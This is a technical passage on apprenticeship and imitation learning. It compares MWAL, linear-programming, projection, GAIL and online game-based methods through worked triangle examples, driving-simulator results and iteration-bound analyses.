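Without an expert, MWAL runs unchanged, and the bound on the number of rounds has the same form. On the triangle it returns half A and half B, which earns 0.5 whatever the weights. This does at least as well as Expert 2 under every allowed reward, so Expert 2's demonstrations add little for a learner that knows the signs of the reward weights. Expert 1's demonstrations help more, because if only the first feature counts, Expert 1 earns 0.7 and the learner without an expert earns 0.5.

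If the signs of the reward weights are unknown, this version gives a very different answer. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021) notes that, with no expert, the safest policy against every reward is the one whose feature expectations have the smallest norm. On the triangle that policy is "go to C", which avoids both features, so planning for the worst case is useful here only if the learner has some idea of what is good.

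### Driving experiments

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a simulator where a car moves through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The three features were collision (0 during contact with another car, $\tfrac12$ otherwise), off-road (0 on the grass, $\tfrac12$ otherwise) and speed ($\tfrac12$, $\tfrac34$ or 1 for the three possible speeds). The "fast" expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

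| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method matched both experts' figures exactly. MWAL had fewer than half as many collisions as the fast expert, and with the bad expert it produced the same figures as with no expert.

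When learning from the fast expert, MWAL did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions. Syed explains that the true reward might depend on speed alone, in which case a slower car would do worse than the expert. But by the same reasoning, the fast expert is already optimal for one allowed reward, so $v^* = 0$ and the theorem guarantees only that MWAL will do no worse than the expert. It does not predict the drop in collisions from 1.1 to 0.5.

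A likely explanation is that the weights never reach zero. Even when speed has most of the weight, avoiding collisions still has some, so the planner avoids collisions when it can do so without losing speed. Syed gives a related explanation based on his analysis of zero-sum games. Under certain conditions, multiplicative weights tends to find, among optimal strategies, the one that gains most when the opponent plays badly. This helps here because the true reward is not really an opponent and will rarely be the worst one possible.

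A second experiment supports this. Syed and colleagues built three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, so again $v^* = 0$ for all three. They scored the expert and MWAL's policy under 10,000 random choices of the true weights, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Expert optimal for | Expert's average value | MWAL's average value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 |
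| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 |

When all the true weight was on the expert's best feature, MWAL did exactly as well as the expert. The averages in the table cannot come from weights that sum to 1, because no policy could then average more than 6.67. They would fit weights drawn separately between 0 and 1, which allow averages up to 10. This difference affects the scale of the averages but not their ranking.

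Both experiments favoured MWAL, because the designers knew the right signs and scored the results using them. They show how much correct signs can help, but don't test what happens when a sign is wrong.

### When the signs are wrong

Under this assumption, a state that scores at least as high as another on every feature must have at least as high a reward. A feature breaks this rule if it is coded backwards or is good only up to a point. For example, a driver may value going faster up to the speed limit and dislike it beyond that, and no single sign for the weight on speed can express both preferences. The designer could instead use a separate indicator for each speed, and include the negatives of those that might be bad.

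On the triangle, the learner's advantage over Expert 2 is $0.1 \times (w_1 + w_2)$. If only the second feature matters and it is in fact harmful, the weights are $(0, -1)$ and the learner does worse than the expert by 0.1, while a feature-matching learner would have lost nothing. Similarly, if the "bad" driver had been demonstrating a crash test, MWAL's safe driving would have been a complete failure. The more a learner departs from the expert by relying on the assumed signs of the weights, the more it can lose if those signs are wrong.

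A positive $v^*$ means that no allowed reward makes the expert optimal, but it does not identify the cause. Expert 2 may visit C by mistake, C may have some merit that the two features do not record, or one of the signs may be wrong. All three explanations give the same $\mu_E$ and $v^* = 0.1$, and MWAL treats each as the expert's mistake. A large $v^*$ is therefore a reason to check the features before trusting the improvement.

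The general form of the game assumes that the true reward is an unknown average of known candidates. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, point out that in practice someone has to determine those candidates first, which is generally not easy. Their own method, intended for suboptimal experts, also takes the designer's best guess at the whole reward and penalises rewards that are far from it. When the penalty is zero, the method reduces to the ordinary game.

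## Linear programs and gradient methods that avoid repeated planning

Every method described so far solves a complete planning problem in each round. The standard planner, value iteration, repeatedly sweeps over all the states, recomputing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. One sweep takes up to $|S|^2|A|$ operations, according to Syed and colleagues, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\ln(H/\varepsilon)/\ln(1/\gamma)$ sweeps. On Abbeel and Ng's grid of 128 by 128 squares, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.1, that is nearly 700 sweeps of up to a billion operations each. Planning starts from the beginning in every round, even if the weights have changed only a little.

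A learner can avoid repeated planning by solving for the policy and the worst-case reward together in one linear program. Or it can still work in rounds but improve its policy only slightly in each one.

### One program over occupancy measures

The value of a policy is linear in its occupancy measure, since $V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s)\,x_{s,a}$. A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies the Bellman flow constraints, one for every state $s$:

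$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = D(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x_{s',a'}\,P(s \mid s',a').$$

The left-hand side counts the discounted visits to $s$. The right-hand side splits those visits into starts in $s$ and arrivals from a state one step earlier. Ordinary planning therefore means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which general-purpose solvers do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, by contrast, the same problem is not convex when written in terms of a policy's parameters.

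Syed and colleagues add a single variable $B$ for the worst margin over the expert. Their algorithm, Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), solves

$$\max_{B,\,x}\; B \quad \text{subject to} \quad B \le \sum_{s,a} \phi_i(s)\,x_{s,a} - \mu_E(i) \;\text{ for every feature } i,$$

together with the flow constraints and $x \ge 0$. The largest possible $B$ is the game value $v^*$ that MWAL approaches round by round. On the 128 by 128 grid, the program has 65,537 unknowns, whereas the matrix game has $4^{16384}$ columns. If each estimated coordinate of $\mu_E$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy's worst margin is within $2\varepsilon$ of $v^*$.

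For the triangle, write $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ for the entries of the three actions at the start. The learner is there once, so they sum to 1. If $y_A$ is the number of discounted visits to A, its flow constraint is $y_A = \tfrac12 x_A + \tfrac12 y_A$, so $y_A = x_A$, and B and C work the same way. For Expert 2 the program shrinks to

$$\max B \quad \text{subject to} \quad B \le x_A - 0.5, \quad B \le x_B - 0.3, \quad x_A + x_B + x_C = 1, \quad x \ge 0.$$

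Adding the two inequalities gives $2B \le x_A + x_B - 0.8 \le 0.2$, so $B$ is at most 0.1. It equals 0.1 only when $x_A = 0.6$ and $x_B = 0.4$, which is the mixture that MWAL found in five planning steps.

In the proof, the two inequalities have equal multipliers, which match the worst-case weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ from the game. Solvers usually return the multipliers along with $x$, so one run gives both the best policy and the worst-case reward.

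### Turning a mixed policy into a single policy

The program returns a table, and the learner still needs a policy. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The same division converts any mixed policy. If the mixed policy picks $\pi_j$ with probability $\lambda_j$, and $x^j$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi_j$, then the equivalent stationary policy is

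$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j x^j_{s,a}}{\sum_{a'} \sum_j \lambda_j x^j_{s,a'}},$$

with any choice of action in states that none of the policies visits.

To prove that the two have the same occupancy measure, let $\hat x = \sum_j \lambda_j x^j$ be that of the mixed policy. Each $x^j$ satisfies the flow constraints. These are linear and the $\lambda_j$ sum to 1, so $\hat x$ satisfies them too. Let $y(s) = \sum_a \hat x_{s,a}$ be the total for state $s$, so that $\hat x_{s,a} = \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,y(s)$. Substituting this into the constraints gives

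$$y(s) = D(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} y(s')\,\hat P(s \mid s'),$$

where $\hat P(s \mid s')$ is the probability that $\hat\pi$ moves from $s'$ to $s$. The discounted visits that $\hat\pi$ really makes satisfy the same equation. If $\delta$ is the difference between two solutions, then $\delta(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\delta(s')\hat P(s \mid s')$. Taking absolute values and summing over $s$ gives $\sum_s|\delta(s)| \le \gamma\sum_{s'}|\delta(s')|$, because the probabilities of leaving each $s'$ sum to 1. As $\gamma$ is below 1, $\delta$ must be zero. So $y$ holds the true visits of $\hat\pi$, and $\hat x$ is its occupancy measure. The proof uses only the flow constraints, so it covers the solution of the linear program as well.

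At each state, the formula gives more weight to policies that visit that state more often. Suppose a mixed policy chooses between two drivers with equal probability, and the first passes a certain junction ten times as often as the second. If the first always turns left there and the second always turns right, the stationary policy turns left with probability 10/11. Its average reward equals the mixed policy's under every reward function. However, it chooses a direction at random on each visit, so in a single run it may turn left once and right the next time, which neither driver would do.

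### Running times and ties

Syed and colleagues measured how many seconds LPAL and MWAL took to reach 95% of the expert's value on gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, averaged over ten trials. The expert was optimal, and the learner knew its feature expectations exactly. The table compares LPAL with the version of MWAL that plans by policy iteration (alternately evaluating a policy and improving it), which was the fastest version in every row but the last.

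| Grid | Features | MWAL (seconds) | LPAL (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35 | 8.6 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 589 | 2.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 576 | 352 | 16 | 22 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 11 | 126 |

The last ratio rises to 208 against MWAL with value iteration. This is the source of the "two orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract, and it comes from the extreme case in which every square has its own feature. With 64 features, LPAL's advantage is a factor of 2.5 to 10 and is smallest on the largest grid. The paper recommends LPAL for large state spaces or many features, but its measurements support the recommendation much better for many features than for large state spaces.

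Another version of MWAL plans with a linear program in every round and averages the occupancy measures into a stationary policy. On the 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, it was the fastest version of MWAL, at 1,128 seconds. But it took more than eight hours on the largest grid, probably because calling the solver so often adds a lot of overhead.

LPAL did worse than MWAL in the driving experiment with three experts. Under random weights, LPAL improved on the experts by 0.59, 0.94 and 0.63 on average, while MWAL improved on them by 1.58, 2.44 and 2.25. Syed and colleagues describe this as a failure to break ties between policies that all beat the expert.

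The same problem appears in the triangle if we add a fourth destination with features $(1, 0.5)$ and the expert always goes to A, at $(1, 0)$. No policy can beat this expert on the first feature, so $v^* = 0$. Every split between A and the new destination achieves this value, so LPAL may return any of them, even though the new destination is at least as good as A under every allowed reward. MWAL always keeps some weight on the second feature, so its planner picks the new destination every time. A second linear program could fix LPAL by maximising the sum of the margins while keeping each one at or above $v^*$.

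The linear program is also hard to scale, because it needs a known model and a variable for every state–action pair. In *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros search only among weighted sums of a few chosen tables, each with one entry per state–action pair. They turn the flow constraints into penalties and minimise the total by stochastic gradient steps that each take little computation. The number of steps depends on the number of tables, not the number of states. However, their bound multiplies any violation of the constraints by more than $1/\varepsilon$, so it is useful only if some weighted sum of the tables comes very close to a real policy that performs well.

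### Policy gradients and adversarial imitation

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, drew on LPAL but dropped the table. Their policy $\pi_\theta$ is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a neural network, and the aim is to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_w\; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta)).$$

If the weights may have any direction and Euclidean length up to 1, the worst ones are the gap $\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta)$ rescaled to length 1. To find how the objective changes with $\theta$, we can hold these weights fixed, because at a maximum a small change in them has no first-order effect. What remains is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$:

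$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; Q(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The learner runs its current policy, estimates this expression from the trajectories and makes rewarding actions slightly more likely. It needs no model of the environment and no planner.

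Suppose a learner on the triangle goes to each destination a third of the time and is being trained to match Expert 1. The gap is $(0.367, -0.033)$, so the weights are about $(0.996, -0.091)$. A planner would send the learner to A every time. If the policy instead has one parameter $\theta_i$ per destination and chooses each with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, a gradient step of size 1 moves it to 41% A, 29% B and 30% C. The distance to the expert falls from 0.368 to 0.286.

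Ho and colleagues guarantee only a local optimum, because the objective is convex in the occupancy measure but not in $\theta$. The loss was small in their tests on 64 by 64 grids, where the learned policies achieved at least 98% of LPAL's performance. On a grid with 65,536 states, their method took about four minutes and LPAL ten. (For these grids they computed the gradients exactly, with a model.)

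Gradient estimates from samples are noisy, so a second version limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step, a technique called trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). This version trained a simulated driver from 610 sensor readings. Ho and colleagues judged the driving close to the human demonstrations, but the average speed was closer for the learned "aggressive" driver (148 km/h against the human's 158) than for the "evasive" one (110 against 150).

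Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, then replaced the linear reward. Their method, GAIL, trains a neural network to estimate the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state–action pair came from the learner and not the expert. The policy takes a TRPO step with $-\log D(s,a)$ as its reward, which favours pairs that look like the expert's, and the two updates alternate. For a fixed policy, the best possible classifier is

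$$D(s,a) = \frac{x^{\pi}_{s,a}}{x^{\pi}_{s,a} + x^{E}_{s,a}},$$

where $x^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. It equals $\tfrac12$ everywhere only when the learner matches the expert's whole occupancy measure.

Such a classifier can detect differences that no feature records. Ho and Ermon see this as the solution to a weakness of linear methods, which can fail to imitate an expert unless someone chooses the features very carefully. But the learner also copies habits and mistakes that well-chosen features would have left out. With enough data from Expert 2, for example, it would learn to go to C one time in five.

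Across nine simulated control tasks, GAIL usually beat behavioural cloning and the linear methods of Ho and colleagues. On the hardest task, a three-dimensional walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tried, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. The linear methods did worse than random actions on a task with a four-legged "ant". However, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as was used to train the expert from the true reward.

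Both methods are now ten years old. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes GAIL as perhaps one of the most influential works in its field and lists several successors, including one that learns from the expert's states without seeing the actions. Others reuse old trajectories so that they need less interaction with the environment, or replace the classifier's probability with a score that can change only gradually between similar inputs. Theorists have also worked on methods that take equally small steps but come with guarantees.

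### Small steps for both players

Online Apprenticeship Learning is one of these. Shani and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a policy player and a reward player, and let each make one small update per episode. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and every state–action pair may have any reward between 0 and 1. (The paper works with costs, which here are 1 minus the reward.) Leaving out the dependence on the step within the episode, the updates after episode $k$ are

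$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\, Q_k(s,a)}, \qquad r_{k+1}(s,a) = \Big[\, r_k(s,a) + \eta'\,(\hat x^E_{s,a} - \hat x^{k}_{s,a}) \Big]_0^1.$$

Here $\eta$ and $\eta'$ are step sizes, $\hat x^E$ and $\hat x^k$ are estimates of the expert's and learner's occupancy measures, and the bracket limits the result to between 0 and 1. Rewards rise where the expert goes more often than the learner. The policy update needs only an estimate of $Q_k$, to which the algorithm adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

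Suppose that only the three destinations on the triangle carry rewards, both step sizes are 1, there is no bonus, and the probabilities start equal and the rewards start at $\tfrac12$. Against Expert 1, the share of A climbs from 33% to 91% by the seventh episode, past the expert's 70%. By then A's reward has begun to fall and B's to rise, and two episodes later the share of A is down to 86%. The policies oscillate around the solution, so the guarantee applies to their average, not to the last policy.

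Shani and colleagues measure the learner by its regret, the total shortfall from the expert over $K$ episodes under whichever fixed reward makes that total largest. To bound it, take any fixed reward $r$. The learner's shortfall under $r$ exceeds its shortfall under the changing rewards $r_k$ by at most the reward player's own regret. The shortfall under the $r_k$ is in turn at most the policy player's regret. Switching between the true $x^E$ and its estimate adds an error twice per episode, so

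$$\text{regret} \le \text{Reg}_\pi + \text{Reg}_r + 2K \max_{r}\,|r \cdot (x^E - \hat x^E)|.$$

Neither player has to find its best move in any round, as long as its average regret shrinks. With $N$ demonstrations, and leaving out logarithms, the theorem gives

$$\text{regret} \le O\!\left(\sqrt{H^4|S|^2|A|K} + \sqrt{H^3|S||A|K^2/N}\right).$$

Dividing by $K$ gives a bound on the average shortfall per episode. Its first term shrinks as the learner runs more episodes, but the second, $\sqrt{H^3|S||A|/N}$, shrinks only with more demonstrations. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at $K = H|S|N$, which is 12,500 episodes for 25 states, 50 steps and ten demonstrations. Beyond that point, the second term makes up most of the bound.

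Abbeel and Ng showed in 2005 that a learner does not need to explore if it has on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ expert demonstrations, enough to learn the dynamics wherever the expert goes. Shani and colleagues tested whether exploration helps, using a small environment and 400 random seeds. The exploration bonus consistently lowered regret, even when the learner had first estimated the dynamics from the demonstrations. Starting from a cloned policy also lowered regret, and with plentiful demonstrations cloning alone was enough.

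They also built a neural-network version and compared it with GAIL on simulated robots, using ten demonstrations. They report that it outperformed GAIL, although their introduction says only that the two are comparable. Rewards linear in the features did almost as well as neural-network rewards, whereas Ho and Ermon had found that linear methods fail on such tasks. One possible reason is that the new method changes the reward gradually, while the earlier linear methods switched to the worst weights for the current policy in every round. The experiments also differ in other ways, so they do not show that this is the cause.

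### What each player does

Zahavy and colleagues, in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, fit most of these methods into a single scheme. Suppose the goal is to minimise a convex function $f$ of the occupancy measure, such as its distance from the expert's. Any such $f$ is the upper envelope of linear functions, so

$$\min_x f(x) = \min_x\,\max_\lambda\,\big(\lambda \cdot x - f^*(\lambda)\big),$$

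where $f^*(\lambda) = \max_y\,(\lambda \cdot y - f(y))$. For a fixed $\lambda$, minimising over $x$ is ordinary planning with the reward $-\lambda$. One player therefore chooses rewards and the other chooses policies, and the error of the average policy is at most the sum of their average regrets. The algorithms differ in how each player moves.

| Method | What it minimises | Reward player | Policy player |
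|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Euclidean distance between feature expectations | best reply to the running mixture | plans fully |
| Max-margin | the same | best reply to the nearest mixture of stored policies | plans fully |
| MWAL | the expert's largest lead on any feature | small step (multiplicative weights) | plans fully |
| Policy gradients | either of the above | best reply to the current policy | one gradient step |
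| GAIL | a divergence between occupancy measures | small step (training the classifier) | one gradient step |
| Online Apprenticeship Learning | the largest shortfall under any allowed reward | small step | small step |

LPAL has no row because it solves for both players at once. Zahavy and colleagues list MWAL as minimising the largest coordinate difference from the expert, but this is true only of the version with signed weights. With non-negative weights, MWAL does not try to match the expert.

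How the policy player updates matters most when the learner has to plan from samples. Planning to accuracy $1/k$ in round $k$ takes on the order of $k^2$ samples, so $K$ rounds take about $K^3$. If the reward player's average regret falls as $1/K$, reaching error $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds and $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples. Zahavy and colleagues show that a policy player that makes one update per round needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, even if the reward player's average regret falls more slowly. Neither figure includes the samples the reward player needs to estimate which states the learner visits.

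The bound for Online Apprenticeship Learning still grows with the number of states. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, remove that dependence for environments whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. Both players again take small steps, and the numbers of episodes and expert samples both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The learner needs only the features of the expert's behaviour, not the actions, so it could in principle learn to drive from a video that doesn't show the driver's hands. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends this work to the kind of general objectives that Zahavy and colleagues describe. In one of its tests, a learner gradually reproduces the behaviour of an expert whose final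 positions form a heart shape.

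## The iteration bounds compared on equal terms

MWAL's published bound grows with $\ln k$ and the projection method's with $k \ln k$. Syed and Schapire call this difference "a tremendous savings" when there are many features, but the two bounds apply to different rewards and use different measures of error. The table leaves out constants, and $C_K$ is the facial distance of the feature expectations polytope.

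| Method | Rewards covered | Error measured by | Rounds to reach error $\varepsilon$ | Work per round | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin and projection, original bound | weights of Euclidean length at most 1 | Euclidean distance | $\frac{kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ | one planning step (max-margin adds a quadratic program) | list of policies, or a mixture |
| Projection, analysed as Frank-Wolfe | same | same | $\frac{kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ | one planning step | mixture |
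| Away steps | same | same | $\frac{kH^2}{C_K^2}\ln\frac{kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ | one planning step and a dot product per stored policy | mixture |
| MWAL | non-negative weights that sum to 1 | shortfall on the worst feature | $\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln k$ | one planning step | equal mixture of every round's policy |
| MWAL with both signs of each feature | absolute weights that sum to at most 1 | largest coordinate difference | $\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(2k+1)$ | same | same |
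| LPAL | as for MWAL | as for MWAL | one solve | a linear program with one unknown per state–action pair, plus one | one stationary policy |

The factor $H^2$ mostly reflects the choice of units. In every iterative row, $H$ matters only relative to $\varepsilon$ or $C_K$, which are measured on the same scale. If the tolerated error is a tenth of the value range, the MWAL bound is therefore the same at $\gamma = 0.9$ as at $\gamma = 0.99$, and so is the Frank-Wolfe bound. Each round is still slower at $\gamma = 0.99$, because value iteration needs about ten times as many sweeps.

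The number of features also affects the work within a round. Syed and colleagues assume that the learner evaluates the new policy's features one at a time. A sweep of evaluation then takes up to $k|S|^2$ operations, compared with $|S|^2|A|$ for a sweep of planning. With 64 features and four actions, evaluation would take 16 times as long as planning. A learner can avoid this by computing the expected visits to each state once and then multiplying them by the features.

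### Where the factor of k comes from

To give the same guarantee as the projection method, MWAL needs each feature and its negative, and must bring every coordinate of the feature expectations within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ of the expert's. Its bound then becomes $kH^2\ln(2k+1)/\varepsilon^2$, which is worse than the Frank-Wolfe bound by a logarithmic factor. Zahavy and colleagues also trace MWAL's advantage to the choice of norm. Multiplicative weights is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method whose bounds depend on how one measures distance.

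For the smaller set of rewards that Abbeel and Ng assume, it is enough for the error to be small in every coordinate. The projection method therefore meets a stricter requirement than necessary, and MWAL with both signs has the better bound when $k$ is large. Using both signs doubles the features, which adds 32% to MWAL's rounds at $k = 10$ and less as $k$ grows, and removes any guarantee of doing better than the expert.

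The factor of $k$ in the projection method's bound is a worst case, because it comes from the diagonal of the cube that contains all feature expectations. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, the block features always sum to 1, so no two vectors of feature expectations are more than $\sqrt2H$ apart. Substituting this distance into the same proof gives a bound of $2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, however many blocks there are. MWAL's bound still contains $\ln k$, so the projection method's bound scales better with $k$ for this kind of feature.

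### Numbers for one setting

If $\gamma = 0.9$, then $H = 10$, and a total error of $\varepsilon = 1$ is a tenth of the value range. Abbeel and Ng allow half of this error for optimisation and half for estimating $\mu_E$, which makes the logarithm-free bound $400k$ rounds. Syed and Schapire allow a third for optimisation, so with no other error terms their published bound is $4{,}050\ln k$ rounds.

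For 10 features, the bounds are 4,000 rounds for the projection method and about 9,300 for MWAL. For 64 features, they are 25,600 and about 16,800. With its original logarithmic factor, the projection bound for 64 features would be about 260,000, roughly 15 times MWAL's. Most of that apparent advantage for MWAL therefore came from a loose analysis of the projection method.

These figures still differ in several conventions, and MWAL's published constant is too small by a factor of 16. The next table removes the differences one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

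| Change | Projection | MWAL | MWAL's bound is smaller from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400k$ | $4{,}050\ln k$ | $k = 37$ |
| Correct MWAL's constant | $400k$ | $64{,}800\ln k$ | $k = 1{,}141$ |
| Put MWAL's features between 0 and 1 | $400k$ | $16{,}200\ln k$ | $k = 219$ |
| Allot half of the error to optimisation in both | $400k$ | $7{,}200\ln k$ | $k = 79$ |
| Allow both signs in MWAL | $400k$ | $7{,}200\ln(2k+1)$ | $k = 95$ |
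| Require the Euclidean guarantee from both | $400k$ | $7{,}200\,k\ln(2k+1)$ | never |

The crossover is therefore very sensitive to bookkeeping. For a few dozen features, these bounds give no good reason to prefer MWAL on speed.

For away steps with the same half of the error, the bound with 10 features is about 360 rounds if the polytope is a simplex with equal sides, the best case, and about 6,600 if it is a cube. With 64 features, the bounds are about 2,600 and 330,000 rounds.

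Experiments have used far fewer rounds than these bounds. Abbeel and Ng ran 30, and Zahavy and colleagues ran 50 in their driving task and 100 in their gridworld. For the 15 features of Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the setting above gives 6,000 rounds for projection and almost 11,000 for MWAL as published. Bounds hundreds of times larger than the round counts used in practice don't reliably predict which method will finish first. The papers on MWAL don't settle this either, since Syed and Schapire report no round counts and Syed and colleagues report running times in seconds.

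The worst-case bound for the linear program is also a poor guide to its actual running time. Syed and colleagues quote a solving time of order $n^{3.5}$ for $n$ constraints and variables. On the grid of 128 by 128 squares, that is roughly the work of 100,000 planning steps by value iteration, but LPAL took 80 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 308 seconds.

### Can a no-regret method beat $1/\varepsilon^2$?

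Zahavy and colleagues claim that any method built on a no-regret algorithm, one whose average regret shrinks to zero, needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If this is true, MWAL could never match the iteration bound of the method with away steps.

The claim starts from the fact that some loss sequences force an average regret of order $1/\sqrt T$ on any algorithm. For example, if an opponent sets every feature's loss by tossing a coin, no choice of weights can do better than average, but after $T$ rounds the luckiest feature is ahead by order $\sqrt T$. In apprenticeship learning, however, the losses come from a planner responding to the weights. MWAL's proof also shows only that the error is at most a multiple of the regret, so a lower limit on the regret does not give one on the error.

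The triangle is a counterexample to the blanket claim. Against Expert 2, MWAL repeats the same five choices forever, and its guaranteed margin after $T$ rounds is at most $0.4/T$ below $v^*$. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes at most 40 rounds, and halving the error only doubles that limit.

Feature matching can behave in the same way. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues point out that Frank-Wolfe is a no-regret scheme. The planner plays its best response, and the reward player follows the leader, picking the weights that would have worked best against the average of all policies so far. The learner returns that average, giving each policy equal probability and using no line search.

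For Expert 1, if the scheme starts from C and the planner breaks ties in favor of A, the planner returns A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A, B, A and then repeats this sequence. After $T$ policies, counting C, the distance to the expert is at most $1.11/T$. The scheme therefore needs at most 110 planning steps to reach 0.01, whereas the projection method, which chooses the best step in each round, needs nearly 900.

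To see why, let $s_T$ be the sum of the gaps $\mu_E - \mu_t$ over the first $T$ policies, so that the distance is $\|s_T\|_2/T$. If a ball of radius $r$ around $\mu_E$ fits inside the polytope, the planner's choice gives

$$\|s_{T+1}\|_2^2 \le \|s_T\|_2^2 - 2r\|s_T\|_2 + \mathrm{diam}(K)^2.$$

The sum can grow only while it is shorter than $\mathrm{diam}(K)^2/(2r)$, so it stays bounded and the distance falls as $1/T$. For experts on the boundary, the sum also stays bounded, by the perceptron cycling theorem, because the planner chooses among finitely many corners. The constant can be very large when there are many features, so the $1/T$ rate may appear only after a very long run.

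*Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) gives a bound with a much better constant but requires more of the policy player. Both players must use "optimistic" multiplicative weights, which counts the latest loss twice, as a forecast that the next one will resemble it. In a zero-sum matrix game with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the error is then of order $(\ln n + \ln m)/T$. Each player moves gradually, which makes the other's losses predictable.

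Apprenticeship learning with known dynamics is such a game, so that assumption carries over. The requirement that the policy player change gradually is harder to meet, because MWAL's planner jumps between corners. Against Expert 2, a switch from A to B changes the margin on each feature by 1. Rakhlin and Sridharan's regret bound depends on the sum of the squared changes, so with jumps like these the bound returns to about $1/\sqrt T$.

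The more general theorem covers convex sets and smooth payoffs, so a learner could instead play over occupancy measures. Each policy update would then be a convex program with about as many unknowns as LPAL, which solves the whole problem at once. If the learner estimates feature expectations from samples, noise also makes the losses less predictable.

Abernethy, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games*, obtain no-regret rates of $1/T^2$, and even linear rates, under extra curvature assumptions. Their $1/T^2$ result recovers a known bound for Frank-Wolfe on sets with curved boundaries, but this bound doesn't apply to a feature expectations polytope because its sides are flat. Zahavy and colleagues suggest optimising over a large curved set inside the polytope, perhaps by mixing each deterministic policy with a random one. However, finitely many mixtures only produce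 another polytope, so they would not provide the required curvature.

A different obstacle does hold back every method that adds one deterministic policy per round, whether or not it uses a no-regret algorithm. Bomze and colleagues describe it for optimisation over a simplex. In apprenticeship terms, give the triangle's learner $k$ destinations instead of three, each with its own feature, and let the expert visit all of them equally often. After $n$ planning steps the learner's mixture contains at most $n+1$ destinations, so

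$$\|\bar\mu - \mu_E\|_2^2 \ge \frac{1}{n+1} - \frac1k.$$

With 10,000 destinations, reaching a distance of 0.2 takes at least 24 planning steps, 0.1 takes at least 99, and 0.05 takes at least 384. These minimums grow roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and they also apply to away steps and max-margin, whose linear rate can appear only once the number of rounds is comparable with the number of features. The limit does not apply to LPAL because it does not build its answer from planned policies.

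### Optimisation error and sampling error

Zahavy and colleagues use the triangle inequality to bound the learner's distance from the true $\mu_E$ by the optimisation error plus the error of the estimate $\hat\mu_E$.

In the earlier example with $k = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors at 0.5, cutting the optimisation error to 0.05 lowers the guaranteed total from 1 to 0.55. This raises the plain Frank-Wolfe bound from 4,000 rounds to 400,000, while away steps on the most favourable polytope need about 200 more rounds. The linear rate saves a great deal of computation, but neither method can bring the guarantee below 0.5 without more demonstrations.

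The triangle example reaches this point after two planning steps, when the projection method is within 0.172 of its target. With ten demonstrations of Expert 1, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate is larger, at 0.2. Away steps get within 0.007 after five, but the estimate would need about 8,600 demonstrations for its typical error to be that small.

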